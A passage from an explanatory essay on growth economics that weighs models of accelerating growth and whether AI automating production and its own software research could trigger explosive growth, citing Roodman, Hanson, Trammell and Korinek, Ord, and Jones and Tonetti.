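Garfinkel mostly tested whether the growth rate rose in proportion to size, which means an exponent of exactly 1. Roodman pointed out that any exponent above zero makes growth accelerate and eventually reach infinity. Rejecting an exponent of 1 therefore rules out Kremer's simplest model but not accelerating growth. Garfinkel accepted this criticism.

His estimate of −0.2 to 0.5 excludes 1, but its upper end is close to the exponent of roughly 0.5 that Roodman finds for population. The range also includes zero, so the population data before 1700 are compatible with both constant growth and growth that would eventually become infinite, even before we allow for errors in the data.

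Roodman also criticised how people compare curves. Any curve fits the data if we call the gaps between them "errors", so a useful model has to specify how large and how random these errors should be. If a curve is too low for several dates in a row, it probably has the wrong shape.

When Roodman fitted his model to data up to 1700, it gave only about a one in ten chance of output being as high as it was in 1820. That result alone would not be very unlikely, but when he fitted the model to all the data, output was above its predictions by a growing margin in 1820, 1870 and 1913, and has fallen increasingly below them since 1960. Roodman concluded that growth may be best described as episodic, with sudden accelerations rather than one smooth trend. He also gives significant weight to the possibility that all the episodes are in the past.

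### What each reading predicts

If growth accelerates smoothly with the size of the economy, it should soon be much faster than today. Roodman treats his equation's prediction of infinite output as a sign that it leaves out something that will eventually matter, such as natural resources. In one simulation where production uses up resources, the same acceleration that would have led to infinite output makes output collapse to zero. He concludes that the world economy may be less stable than the last two centuries suggest and could grow enormously or shrink.

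If the Industrial Revolution was a one-off change, there is no trend of acceleration to extrapolate. Growth could stay near its present rate, or decline if the important inventions run out.

Hanson bases his forecast of doubling times measured in weeks on the view that growth rises in steps, so this view does not necessarily imply modest forecasts. In his illustration, the new era first becomes noticeable in 2041, and by 2047 output has grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years.

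Whether past growth accelerated smoothly or in steps matters more for predicting when growth will speed up than for judging whether it could. Roodman notes that a series of ever faster steps could also lead towards infinity. Anyone who predicts that growth will not speed up again has to argue that the last step has already happened, and the shape of the past curve doesn't show this.

### Why a few accelerations cannot fix the odds of another

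Suppose we count two eras, foraging and farming, each of which gave way to a faster one. Laplace's rule then gives a chance of

$$\frac{2+1}{2+2} = 75 \text{ percent}$$

that the industrial era will do the same. Garfinkel also thinks that this way of reasoning gives a probability above 50 percent. But two successes out of two are weak evidence. They would happen 81 percent of the time if the chance in each era were 90 percent, and still 25 percent of the time if it were 50 percent.

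The calculation also gives no date, and to estimate one we have to decide how to measure time. If accelerations occur at random over the years, two in 12,000 years imply a chance of about 2 percent in the next century. Christiano thinks their timing depends on how fast the economy is growing, so we should count doublings of output instead. By Roodman's figures, output has doubled about 15.5 times since 10,000 BCE, which works out to one acceleration for every 7.7 doublings. At 3 percent growth, output would double 4.3 times in the next century, and the chance of an acceleration would be about 42 percent.

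So the same two events give either 2 or 42 percent. The difference comes from an assumption about what causes accelerations, so more accurate population data would not resolve it. Counting doublings makes sense if larger economies produce more new ideas or can support new kinds of production. Counting years makes more sense if accelerations depend on rare outside events, such as a change in climate.

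Hanson's forecasts vary in a similar way. The preferred version of his model gives a doubling time of about two weeks in the next era, but the four-term version gives anything from 0.05 to 4 years. The date when that era starts depends on what he assumes stays constant across eras. If each era multiplies output by the same factor, the next one should have begun in 1976 or 1996. If each era's own term doubles the same number of times while it dominates, the next one should begin in 2067 or 2075.

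The long-run data also have a selection effect. When Roodman starts his simulations a million years ago, output never takes off in about 98 percent of them. People in such a world would probably not study economic growth, so those who do will find successful accelerations in their past. Finding them doesn't show that they were likely.

### How large a bounded acceleration can be

Even if we knew that growth would level off again, we would not know how much output would rise first. The table shows how much it would rise if growth were constant for 20 years.

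| Growth rate per year | Output after 20 years, starting from 1 |
|---|---|
| 3 percent | 1.8 |
| 10 percent | 6.7 |
| 30 percent | 190 |

After 20 years of steady growth at 30 percent, the economy is more than 100 times as large as it would have been at 3 percent.

Even a temporary acceleration can leave the economy much larger. Suppose that growth rises evenly from 3 to 30 percent over ten years, stays at 30 percent for only one year, and falls evenly back to 3 percent by year 20. Output would then be about 20 times its starting level. With steady 3 percent growth it would be 1.8 times its starting level, so the acceleration makes the economy about 11 times as large as it would otherwise have been.

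Hanson makes a similar point about a new era in which output doubles every two years, a slow pace compared with his other forecasts. If the era lasted for 20 doublings, it would end after only 40 years, with output about a million times as large.

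## Whether AI could restart the feedback between output and ideas

The population feedback stopped speeding up growth when richer people no longer had more children. The main reply to the sceptical argument is that AI could replace the additional people. Investment can't quickly enlarge the human workforce, because parents decide how many children to have and children take about two decades to grow up, but a company that wants more AI workers can buy more chips and copy its software onto them. AI would therefore make labour an accumulable input, meaning one that people can increase by investing output in it.

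Davidson made this reply in his 2021 report. *The Transformative Effects of AI on International Economics* (2023), a literature review, summarises his version of the feedback as more ideas leading to more AI systems, which produce more ideas. In 2023, Erdil and Besiroglu argued from returns to scale that growth can speed up once investment can double the workforce along with the other inputs, because doubling every input more than doubles output. They thought explosive growth was plausible if AI could do most human work, but that high confidence in it was unwarranted.

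Economists now usually distinguish two versions of the feedback. In the machine loop, machines do all the work and the output is used to buy more machines. In the software loop, AI systems improve the software that runs them.

### Output that buys more machines

With a fixed number of workers, doubling the machines raises output by only 26 percent if capital earns a third of income. But if machines can do everything that people do, twice as many machines produce twice as much. Trammell and Korinek write the extreme case as

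$$Y = AK + BL$$

where $K$ is the number of machines, $L$ is the number of workers, and $A$ and $B$ are what each machine and each worker produces in a year. As machines accumulate, the workers' contribution becomes negligible. If people invest a share $s$ of output in new machines and a share $d$ of the machines wears out each year, the economy grows at about

$$g = sA - d$$

The table assumes that people invest 25 percent of output and that 5 percent of machines wear out each year.

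| Yearly output of a machine, relative to its cost | Growth rate of output per year |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7.5 percent |
| 1 | 20 percent |
| 1.4 | 30 percent |
| 2 | 45 percent |

So replacing all labour would push growth past the 30 percent threshold only if the machines were productive enough and people invested enough. But growth would speed up whenever machines improved, whereas in the modern economy steady improvement in technology produces only steady growth. If $A$ started at 0.5 and rose by 2 percent a year, growth would climb from 7.5 to 30 percent in 52 years. If people also invested half of output, growth would start at 20 percent and pass 30 percent after 17 years.

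This loop could start even if machines don't get cheaper, because rising wages would eventually make them competitive. Suppose a machine that can do any job costs ten times as much as a worker. If wages rise by 2 percent a year and the machine's cost stays the same, the two will cost the same after about 116 years. Trammell and Korinek conclude that rapid growth will probably come eventually if people can build such machines at some price.

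Land would still limit this process. Trammell and Korinek put the share of income that goes to natural resources at below 5 percent. If it is 5 percent and stays there, the long-run growth rate is

$$g_Y = \frac{g_A}{0.05}$$

where $g_A$ is now the growth rate of technology in general. Technology that improves by 1 percent a year would support output growth of 20 percent, compared with 1.5 percent today if population is constant. The economy would approach that rate slowly. With the investment rate and machines from the table's first row, growth would start at about 8 percent and reach only 12 percent after 50 years. This is the bounded acceleration that the sceptical argument predicts, but the bound is more than ten times the present rate.

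### Software that improves software

Companies can copy better software onto existing chips almost at once, so the software loop could be much faster than one that needs new factories. Researchers model it with the equation for ideas that Kremer and Jones used:

$$g_A = \frac{qN^{\psi}}{A^{1-\varphi}}$$

$A$ is now the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much research it can do with a given amount of computing, and $N$ is total research effort. If AI does all the research, effort equals computing power $C$ multiplied by efficiency, so $N = CA$. With a fixed stock of chips, this gives

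$$g_A \propto A^{\psi(1-1/R)}, \qquad R = \frac{\psi}{1-\varphi}$$

$R$ is the returns term from Jones's theory of steady growth. It measures how many times software eventually doubles when research input doubles once. Since doubling software also doubles research input, growth accelerates only if $R$ is above 1.

Suppose that $\psi = 1$, so that doubling research effort doubles software's growth rate at a given level of software. If $R$ is 1.2, each doubling of software raises its growth rate by about 12 percent ($2^{1/6} = 1.12$). If $R$ is 0.8, each doubling cuts the growth rate by about 16 percent ($2^{-1/4} = 0.84$). In the table, the first doubling takes a year.

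| Returns $R$ | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 10.7 months | 4.2 months | 6.3 years |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years |
| 0.8 | 14.3 months | 57 months | 24.6 years |

With returns ($R$) of 1.2, software would in theory become infinitely efficient after about nine years. With returns of 0.8 it never would, but it would still become about 1,000 times as efficient within 25 years. A loop too weak to accelerate can therefore have large effects if its early doublings are fast. Duplicated work would not move the threshold, but it would make growth change more slowly. At $\psi = 0.5$, the growth rate rises by 6 percent with $R = 1.2$ and falls by 8 percent with $R = 0.8$.

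Estimates of $R$ differ greatly between fields. If $R$ for software were about 1/3, as Bloom and colleagues estimate for the whole American economy, the software loop would fade quickly, with each doubling cutting growth to a quarter. Trammell and Korinek also cite the economists Lorenz Ekerdt and Kai-Jie Wu, who get about 3/5 after accounting for the fall in researchers' average ability as more people went into research. AI companies could avoid this fall by running many copies of their best system.

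For computer chips, efficiency has grown so much faster than the research workforce that $R$ comes out at about 5. For AI software, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson found that the computing needed for a given capability has roughly halved each year, somewhat faster than the number of researchers has grown, which would put returns above 1. But both estimates leave out help from other fields, such as better materials or faster computers for experiments, so the true returns may be lower.

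Even if returns are too low for lasting acceleration, automating research could cause a burst of growth. Trammell and Korinek calculate that if AI software were as efficient as the human brain, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly as many as there are human researchers worldwide. The capacity of Nvidia chips in use has doubled about every ten months for the past six years. But if research alone were automated and $R$ stayed at 1/3, the long-run growth rate of technology would rise only from a third to a half of the population growth rate.

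### How the loops reinforce each other

Better technology raises output, output buys more machines, and some of those machines do research. Trammell and Korinek describe this combination with

$$Y \propto AK^{\alpha}, \qquad g_A \propto \frac{K^{\xi}}{A^{1-\varphi}}$$

where $\alpha$ and $\xi$ (xi) measure how much production and research depend on machines. Since machines accumulate in proportion to output, in the long run $K$ is proportional to $A^{1/(1-\alpha)}$. Growth accelerates if

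$$\xi > (1-\alpha)(1-\varphi)$$

If machines do all the work, $1-\alpha$ is land's share of income. The condition then has the same form as in the Malthusian economy, with machines in place of people.

The result depends heavily on land's share. With $\varphi = -2$, which matches the modern decline in research productivity, and a land share of a third, Kremer's population feedback was only just strong enough to keep growth from slowing. With a land share of 5 percent, $\xi$ only has to exceed 0.15. Fully automated production could therefore create a stronger feedback than population ever did, even though ideas are now hard to find. But if people still had to do most production work and $\alpha$ stayed at 1/3, $\xi$ would have to exceed 2, which is implausibly high. Land's share would also probably rise once machines became abundant, which would weaken the feedback and could eventually end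 the acceleration.

Davidson and colleagues extend this reasoning to an economy with many research sectors that help one another. They find that growth becomes superexponential if the technological feedback between sectors and the economic feedback from higher spending on research together outweigh diminishing returns. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, restate the condition with a table of numbers, the matrix $M$. Each entry gives the percentage change in the speed at which one input accumulates when another input rises by 1 percent. Growth accelerates if

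$$\rho(M) > 1$$

where $\rho(M)$, the matrix's dominant eigenvalue, measures how strongly all the loops together amplify an improvement.

A simplified case with two sectors shows how the loops add up. Suppose AI does all software research and accounts for a share $f$ of the research effort on chips, and that better chips and better software both increase the amount of research AI can do. If effort enters one for one, growth accelerates when

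$$R_{\text{software}} + fR_{\text{chips}} > 1$$

With returns of 0.9, the software loop alone would fade. But if AI also accounts for 5 percent of chip research, where returns are 5, the total is $0.9 + 0.05 \times 5 = 1.15$, and growth accelerates. A little automation in a field with high returns can be enough to raise the total above 1.

In the main simulation by Davidson and colleagues, AI fully automates software research and 5 percent of research in other sectors. When calibrated to recent trends in AI progress, the model reaches a singularity within six years, meaning that quantities in its equations become infinite, as in the curve that von Foerster fitted to population.

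The six-year figure depends heavily on the simulation's assumptions. The simulation assumes full automation of software research, so its result is not evidence of when or whether that will happen. The calibration also assumes that the returns seen in recent AI progress continue at efficiency levels far beyond any yet observed. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks do not overturn the result if AI takes over the remaining tasks fast enough, which is a strong condition. The simulation is good evidence that partial automation across several sectors can matter more than it seems to in any one of them, but weak evidence about timing.

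### How long one trip round the loop takes

Most of these models treat improvement as continuous, but an AI system must be built and trained before it can help design its successor. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls the length of each such cycle the generation time, a term from the study of populations and epidemics. He proves that capability can become infinite at a finite date only if generation times shrink towards zero fast enough. If they have any lower limit above zero, only finitely many improvements can happen before a given date, and each adds a finite amount.

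Ord illustrates this with a model that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. In the model, AI takes over the work of making computers faster, so each doubling of speed halves the time to the next doubling. If the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year and the third six months, and speed becomes infinite after four years. If no doubling can take less than three months, computers are instead 32 times as fast after four years, and their speed then grows exponentially, increasing 16-fold each year.

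The length of a human generation similarly limits the population feedback. If each generation lasts 25 years and is twice as large as the last, population grows by only 2.8 percent a year.

For AI, generation times vary with what people are trying to improve. Ord puts them at decades for a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing machines, months for a better way to train a model, and seconds for changes to the software around an existing model. He expects the fastest loops to run out of improvements soon unless the slower ones advance too.

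In the path he considers most likely, progress starts at human speed, accelerates as AI shortens each cycle, settles at a much higher exponential rate and finally levels off as software approaches a ceiling. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a different model. In that model, the length of the development cycle limits how strongly progress can amplify itself, and rising research difficulty can later end the amplification.

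This is a strong argument against taking the infinities literally, but it does little to rule out explosive growth. Growth would stay below 30 percent a year only if each trip around the feedback loop that doubles output took more than 2.6 years. Building power plants and chip factories might take that long, but training a new model does not. Ord also points out that AI could make research ten times as fast, fitting a decade of progress into each year, without any further acceleration.

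### Small differences near the threshold

Small differences in returns also lead to opposite outcomes in the models, with returns slightly above 1 leading to infinity and returns slightly below 1 leading to a slowdown. Ord warns that if measurements put returns anywhere near 1, researchers will find it extremely hard to tell which outcome to expect, because they can measure intelligence only roughly.

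Current estimates of $R$ fall near the border. Cunningham and colleagues collect several estimates of how fast AI software improves, measured by how much less computing a given capability requires each year. They assume research effort has roughly tripled each year, because staff at leading laboratories has grown two- to threefold a year and the supply of chips about 3.3-fold. They then estimate $R$ by dividing the logarithm of software progress by the logarithm of effort growth.

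| What the estimate covers | Yearly improvement in software efficiency | Implied $R$ |
|---|---|---|
| Initial training of small models | 1.5-fold | 0.37 |
| Initial training of the largest models | 2.5-fold | 0.83 |
| Initial training, an earlier estimate | 3-fold | 1.0 |
| All stages of development | 3.5-fold | 1.14 |
| All stages of development, a 2026 estimate | 10-fold | 2.1 |

The implied returns range from well below 1 to more than 2, so the data do not yet show whether software could drive its own acceleration. These estimates would be uncertain even if researchers agreed on the rate of software progress, because nobody outside the laboratories knows exactly how much effort went into that progress.

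The sharp threshold comes partly from assuming that returns stay constant. If they fall as software improves, a loop can start above 1 and later drop below it. Ord adds that a measurement over a short period cannot show whether growth will continue to infinity, because that depends on returns at levels nobody has reached. For economic forecasts, however, that question matters less than how far software gets before returns fall.

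### Why returns might be lower than they look

Some parts of software can improve only up to a limit. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of code that uses half of a chip's capacity, which can become at most twice as efficient. Other algorithms have improved by factors of thousands and may improve much further. Fast progress over a few years could come from one-time improvements.

Research also requires experiments, and AI companies need computing power to run them. By one estimate, about 90 percent of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to work other than final training runs. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) explains that if progress needs cognitive work and experiments in roughly fixed proportions, more AI researchers will not help much without more chips. Attempts to measure how far cognitive work and experiments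 can replace each other have been inconclusive.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) adds training data as another possible limit. It also points out that earlier technologies had feedback loops, since better chips have long powered better tools for designing chips. A feedback loop is therefore not enough to cause an explosion. AI would differ from earlier technologies because it could take over the researchers' share of the work.

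Some economists doubt that more research effort can raise the growth rate without limit. Trammell and Korinek describe models in which technology growth approaches a maximum as the number of researchers rises, perhaps because scientists must finish one experiment before they can plan the next. Automation would then bring growth to its maximum sooner but would not raise that maximum. The kind of competition Aghion and Howitt describe could also keep companies from using all the research capacity that AI gives them.

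Trammell and Korinek also give reasons why AI research might have higher returns than human research. A company can combine computing power into one larger system, while human researchers can share their thoughts only slowly. A large system might also find useful combinations of ideas that are too complex for any person to consider.

Another objection is to how the standard equation measures research effort. It treats doubling efficiency as equivalent to doubling the number of researchers, so enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) rejects this assumption, which implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. The paper's alternative model separates efficiency, meaning research output per unit of computing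 on tasks AI can already do, from capability, the share of research tasks AI can do at all. Running more copies of an AI does not by itself increase capability, so estimates based on efficiency alone could overstate the strength of the feedback loop. They could also understate it, because they leave out the gains from making systems more capable.

### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues try to measure whether AI progress could already keep accelerating without any growth in the number of human researchers or the supply of chips. Their condition multiplies three quantities:

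$$R \times \varepsilon_{1} \times \varepsilon_{2} > 1$$

Here $\varepsilon_1$ is the proportional gain in research productivity when AI capability rises by one point, and $\varepsilon_2$ is how many points capability gains for a proportional improvement in software. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests of AI systems. They take $R$ to be 1, because software efficiency and research effort both roughly tripled each year, and $\varepsilon_2$ to be 6.5. The condition then requires

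$$\varepsilon_1 > \frac{1}{6.5} \approx 0.15$$

So each one-point rise in the index has to make AI research at least 15 percent more productive. Cunningham and colleagues use reports of how much AI helps engineers to estimate the actual gain at about 9 percent since companies introduced coding agents, AI systems that write and test programs on their own. The product is then about 0.6. By this estimate, current feedback speeds up progress but is too weak to sustain an acceleration by itself.

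The conclusion is sensitive to the rate of software progress. If software efficiency improved tenfold a year and the other estimates stayed the same, the threshold would drop to about 7 percent, below the current gain of 9 percent. If research effort has grown faster than assumed, the threshold would be higher. Cunningham and colleagues also find that the gain per point has been rising recently. In a note for METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, two of them say that the calibration is very loose and that they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

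Better estimates would need data from inside AI companies. The figures available so far are mostly self-reported, and they measure different things.

| Who reported it | Self-reported figure |
|---|---|
| Technical workers in a METR survey | AI makes them 1.4 to 2 times as productive |
| Anthropic, on its Claude Mythos Preview model | Productivity gain of roughly 4 times |
| Anthropic | Lines of code merged per engineer per day rose about 8-fold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026 |
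| OpenAI, July 2026 | The share of research computing used for internal coding by AI rose 100-fold in six months |

None of these figures directly measures research progress. Engineers may merge more code because AI writes longer programs, and people often misjudge how much a tool helps them. OpenAI's share grew 100-fold in six months, so it must have started at or below 1 percent, and the increase measures the company's use of AI rather than its gains from it. Still, the figures all show heavy or growing use of AI in research.

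Tests of the systems give more mixed results. Cunningham and colleagues report that recent models generally beat people who are given 8 to 40 hours to solve optimisation problems, but fail most complex debugging tasks. These results also come from the companies that built the models, and solving test problems is easier than running a research project.

A fast software loop might also have little effect on the wider economy. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve AI, from broad ones, which raise economic output. AI might become extremely good at optimising programs, where a computer can check the result immediately, without becoming much better at work that is harder to judge. They cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine out of ten of whom saw no effect of AI on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. The executives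 expected AI to raise productivity by an average of 1.4 percent over the next three years.

National statistics do not yet show the machine loop either. Trammell and Korinek update a test by the economist William Nordhaus to 2025 and find that growth has not sped up and that machines still complement workers more than they replace them. This is useful evidence about the machine loop, because a growing stock of machines would show up in investment and in the share of income going to their owners. It is much weaker evidence about the software loop, which could speed up inside a few companies before visibly affecting national output.

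## Tasks that stay slow as the next limit on growth

Both feedback loops are strongest when machines can do all the work. If people still have to do some of it, their part can limit total output however fast the machines become. Michael Kremer, who built the model of population and ideas described above, developed a theory of such weak links in 1993. He was partly inspired by the 1986 Challenger space shuttle disaster, which was caused by a faulty rubber seal called an O-ring, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026).

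### Why unlimited output of one task is not enough

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, turn this idea into a model that they fit to American data. Total output $Y$ depends on the amount $Y_i$ of each task that people or machines complete:

$$Y = \left(\sum_i Y_i^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

The number $\sigma$ (sigma), called the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily more of one task can make up for too little of another. If $\sigma$ is below 1, production needs every task. With two tasks and $\sigma = 1/2$, the formula becomes

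$$Y = \frac{1}{1/Y_1 + 1/Y_2}$$

| Output of the fast task | Output of the slow task | Total output |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.33 |
| 20 | 2 | 1.82 |
| Unlimited | 2 | 2 |

Unlimited output of the fast task only doubles the total, which can never exceed the output of the slow one.

Within a single task, however, this model treats machines and people as perfect substitutes, so companies use whichever is cheaper. A word processor can completely replace a typist, but adding more word processors can't make up for a missing electrician.

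Jones and Tonetti set $\sigma$ at 0.3, relying on studies of how easily capital replaces labour in the economy as a whole. Those studies mostly give values between 0.3 and 0.7, but the true $\sigma$ should be lower because the estimates also include the effect of tasks moving from people to machines. A low value also fits the fall in the share of business income that goes to the owners of information technology, from about 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3 percent recently, even though computing power grew enormously. If computers could easily replace everything else, their share should have risen.

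### How much free software would add

Suppose that a group of tasks accounts for a share $s$ of the economy, and that machines can suddenly do unlimited amounts of them for free. If nothing else changes, output rises by the factor

$$\left(\frac{1}{1-s}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{1-\sigma}}$$

Software makes up about 2 percent of the American economy. With $\sigma = 1/2$, free and unlimited software would make the country richer by a factor of $1/0.98$, or about 2 percent. With Jones and Tonetti's preferred value of $\sigma = 0.3$, the gain is less than 1 percent.

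They also consider unlimited automation of all cognitive work, meaning anything a person could do remotely on a computer. They assume this work accounts for half of all wages, or a third of the economy.

| $\sigma$ | Gain from unlimited software | Gain from unlimited cognitive work |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.9 percent | 19 percent |
| 0.5 | 2 percent | 50 percent |
| 0.75 | 6 percent | 238 percent |
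| 1 | Unlimited | Unlimited |

The cognitive example probably understates the gain, because it leaves the replaced workers idle. If they all moved to the remaining human tasks and were equally good at them, the number of workers on those tasks would double. At $\sigma = 0.3$, output would then rise by about 48 percent instead of 19, and further investment would add more. Even so, this would be a one-time gain, not a lasting increase in the growth rate.

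### What automation contributed after 1950

To find out how much automation has mattered so far, Jones and Tonetti studied total factor productivity in American private business from 1950 to 2023. They also studied farming since 1950 and four industries from 1987 to 2017. Official statistics cover output, wages and capital income, but not when machines took over each task.

Jones and Tonetti therefore asked OpenAI's Deep Research, an AI tool, to list for each sector 100 to 150 essential tasks that existed in both 1950 and today and that people could in principle do. It then estimated what percentage of each task was automated in different years. By these estimates, machines did 33 percent of private-business tasks in 1950, 55 percent in 1975, 72 percent in 2000 and 81 percent in 2023. They took over about 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks each year.

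Jones and Tonetti then split productivity growth into a baseline and a gain from using machines:

$$\text{productivity growth} = b + s_K\,m$$

Here $s_K$ is capital's share of income and $m$ is how much faster machines improve at their tasks than people do at theirs. The baseline $b$ covers people's own improvement and everything else. For private business, $b$ is about −0.1 percent a year, $s_K$ averages 0.35 and $m$ is 3.6 percentage points, which together give productivity growth of about 1.2 percent a year.

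If machines had kept improving after 1950 but never taken over new tasks, their work would have become so cheap that capital's share of income would have fallen almost to zero, instead of rising to 42 percent. Further improvements would then have added almost nothing to productivity. In this calculation, 87 percent of productivity growth disappears. Productivity would have risen by about 12 percent over the 73 years instead of about 140 percent.

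The lost growth is about 1 percentage point a year, roughly half of the usual 2 percent growth in income per person. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk by Jones and Tonetti, similarly attributes "around half" of past growth to automation.

The 87 percent figure is fragile. It falls to 57 percent if $\sigma$ is 0.1 and rises to 134 percent if $\sigma$ is 0.5, which implies that productivity would have declined without further automation. The AI tool's estimates matter even more. If tasks moved to machines only half as fast as estimated, the advantage of machines over people shrinks from 3.6 points to 0.1, and almost all productivity growth must have come from something else. Jones and Tonetti call this measurement heroic, and they have not yet repeated it often enough to calculate a margin of error. The study is good evidence that spreading machines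 to new tasks could explain most past growth, but not that it did.

### Two simulations of the future

For their forecasts, Jones and Tonetti add the equation for ideas, with returns to research of 1/3, as in Bloom and colleagues. Automation raises output, part of which pays for research, and research improves machines until they can take over more tasks. The simulations differ in how fast machines improve relative to people.

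If AI continues the pattern of private business since 1950, growth in income per person rises from 2 percent a year to only 2.5 percent by 2075. In that case, people in 2060 are 13 percent richer than they would be with constant growth. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they do in the computer industry, growth starts at 4.2 percent, passes 6 percent by 2030 and is close to 10 percent by 2040, and income becomes infinite around 2060.

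Growth does not become infinite if people must always do some essential tasks. In one version of the model, machines can never do 3 percent of tasks, and growth eventually falls to 0.5 percent a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people improve at their work. But over the next 75 years of the slow simulation, this version looks almost the same as one with full automation. We therefore couldn't tell from several more decades of ordinary growth whether a permanent limit exists.

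The slow simulation is also less modest than it looks. Without a permanent limit, its long-run growth rate is

$$g = \frac{\Phi n}{1-\Phi}$$

where $n$ is population growth and $\Phi$ (phi) measures the strength of the whole feedback loop. With $n$ at 1 percent and $\Phi$ at 0.95, growth eventually approaches 19 percent a year, though this takes far longer than a century. At 0.9 it would approach 9 percent, and above 1 it would accelerate without limit. Jones and Tonetti's estimate for the computer industry is about 2. As with software returns, a small error in measuring the loop can therefore change the long-run forecast completely.

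A simpler relation shows how fast automation would have to be to produce explosive growth. When machines take over a share $x$ of the remaining human tasks each year, the same workers can concentrate on fewer tasks. If capital's share of income is steady and people do not get better at individual tasks, income per person grows at about

$$g_y = \frac{x}{1-\sigma}$$

The table uses $\sigma = 0.3$.

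| Remaining human tasks automated each year | Growth of income per person |
|---|---|
| 1.7 percent, as in private business since 1950 | 2.4 percent |
| 4.2 percent, as in the computer industry | 6 percent |
| 14 percent | 20 percent |
| 21 percent | 30 percent |

Weak links therefore do not prevent growth of 30 percent a year, but to reach that rate, automation would have to be about 12 times as fast as in the past.

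### Why electricity and computers did not speed up growth

Optimists about AI have to explain why inventions such as electricity, computers and the internet left American growth near 2 percent. According to Conversable Economist, Jones points out in a 2026 *Journal of Economic Perspectives* article that many of these inventions even automated parts of research, for example by providing better instruments.

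Slow adoption explains part of this, because a large effect spread over 50 years adds little to growth in any single year. In testimony to the US Senate, Rinehart (2026) quotes the economic historian Paul David, who called the electrification of factories "a long-delayed and far from automatic business". Jones gives the modern example of self-driving cars, which are still spreading more than 20 years after a 2005 race for driverless vehicles.

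But growth stayed at 2 percent even after people had adopted all these inventions, which slow adoption does not explain. In another reading, which Jones offers, the great inventions kept growth from falling. Ideas were getting harder to find, so the economy needed electricity and then computers to keep growing at the same rate. In his slides, Jones (2025) calls this the Red Queen theory, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run to stay in the same place. If so, AI might be the next invention to keep growth at 2 percent for a while. Jones considers this pessimistic but possible.

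In *The Great Inflection?*, a 2023 debate with Besiroglu about AI and explosive growth, the innovation economist Matt Clancy supposes that machines take over 1 percent of research tasks each year. The freed workers move to the remaining tasks, so each of those gets 1 percent more labour. If each task also takes 1 percent more hours every year because ideas get harder to find, the two forces balance and the pace of progress does not change.

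This balance would end if automation sped up. If machines took over 3 percent of the tasks each year and ideas kept getting harder to find at the same rate, the growth rate would rise by about 2 percent a year, from 2 percent to 4 percent after 35 years.

The Red Queen theory fits Jones and Tonetti's calculation, in which most productivity growth disappears without new automation. It also answers the objection that past inventions had no effect. But the theory requires the gains from new inventions to have roughly matched the growing difficulty of research for 150 years. That match is less of a coincidence if growth corrects itself, as in Jones's formula, where unusually fast progress uses up the easier ideas sooner.

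### Whether AI would follow the old pattern

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, accepts the model as a description of the past but doubts that it captures what is new about AI. In the model, each new idea improves machines in every task, whether or not that task is holding back production. Coey expects companies to aim their research at the bottlenecks, where the rewards are greatest. He adds that the model has no separate loop in which AI improves AI. He also suggests that AI might make researchers more productive by helping them combine earlier work and choose better experiments.

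Clancy had already answered the point about incentives in his debate with Besiroglu. Rising wages have long given companies a reason to automate expensive work, and spending on research rose greatly, but growth stayed at 2 percent. Jones and Tonetti's measured rate of automation also includes the effects of these incentives. Coey's objection therefore matters only if AI makes it easier than before to direct research at bottlenecks.

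Coey's proposal to add digital workers to the model is stronger, because companies could accumulate them through investment. He also points out that people and AI often do a task together. In Jones and Tonetti's model, a better computer never makes a person better at a task that people still do, so the model leaves out the gain from working together.

In a July 2026 blog post, Bayesian Investor accepts most of the model but expects much faster automation, predicting robots that can do general work as well as a typical person by around 2030 and economic growth of at least 30 percent by 2040. Growth reaches 13 percent by 2040 in the fastest scenario of a later draft by Jones and Tonetti.

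If people do 19 percent of tasks today, automation would have to reduce that share to 1 percent in 14 years for income per person to grow by 30 percent a year. That is possible if one general system can learn most of the remaining tasks at about the same time, but very unlikely if engineers have to automate them one by one, as they have in the past.

Bayesian Investor bases this forecast partly on METR's tests, in which AI systems complete increasingly long tasks. Those tests measure work on computers, and Bayesian Investor assumes that physical work will follow the same trend. The early demonstrations of robot dexterity cited in the post are weak evidence that robots will be cheap and reliable enough to replace most manual workers within a few years. But the statistics Jones and Tonetti use end between 2017 and 2023, so they could hardly show a recent break from the past pattern.

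The list of necessary tasks may also change. Jones and Tonetti give examples of work that people may do for decades, such as rewiring an old building, teaching in a kindergarten or comforting a patient with dementia. Bayesian Investor replies that machines will soon do whichever of these tasks growth requires, and that the others do not matter for growth. For example, a company might construct new buildings with wiring that robots can install instead of waiting for robots that can rewire old ones.

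Jones and Tonetti's model allows for new ways of doing the same task, such as tilling soil with oxen or satellite-guided tractors instead of by hand. But it assumes a fixed set of tasks, so companies in the model cannot avoid a weak link by making something that doesn't need it. On the other hand, people may value some work because a person does it. If they spend more of their income on live concerts or personal care as other goods get cheaper, such work would still limit measured growth.

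Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, found that experts' forecasts differed mainly because the experts disagreed about the economic effects of highly capable AI, rather than about how fast AI would improve.

### Regulation, experiments and the physical world

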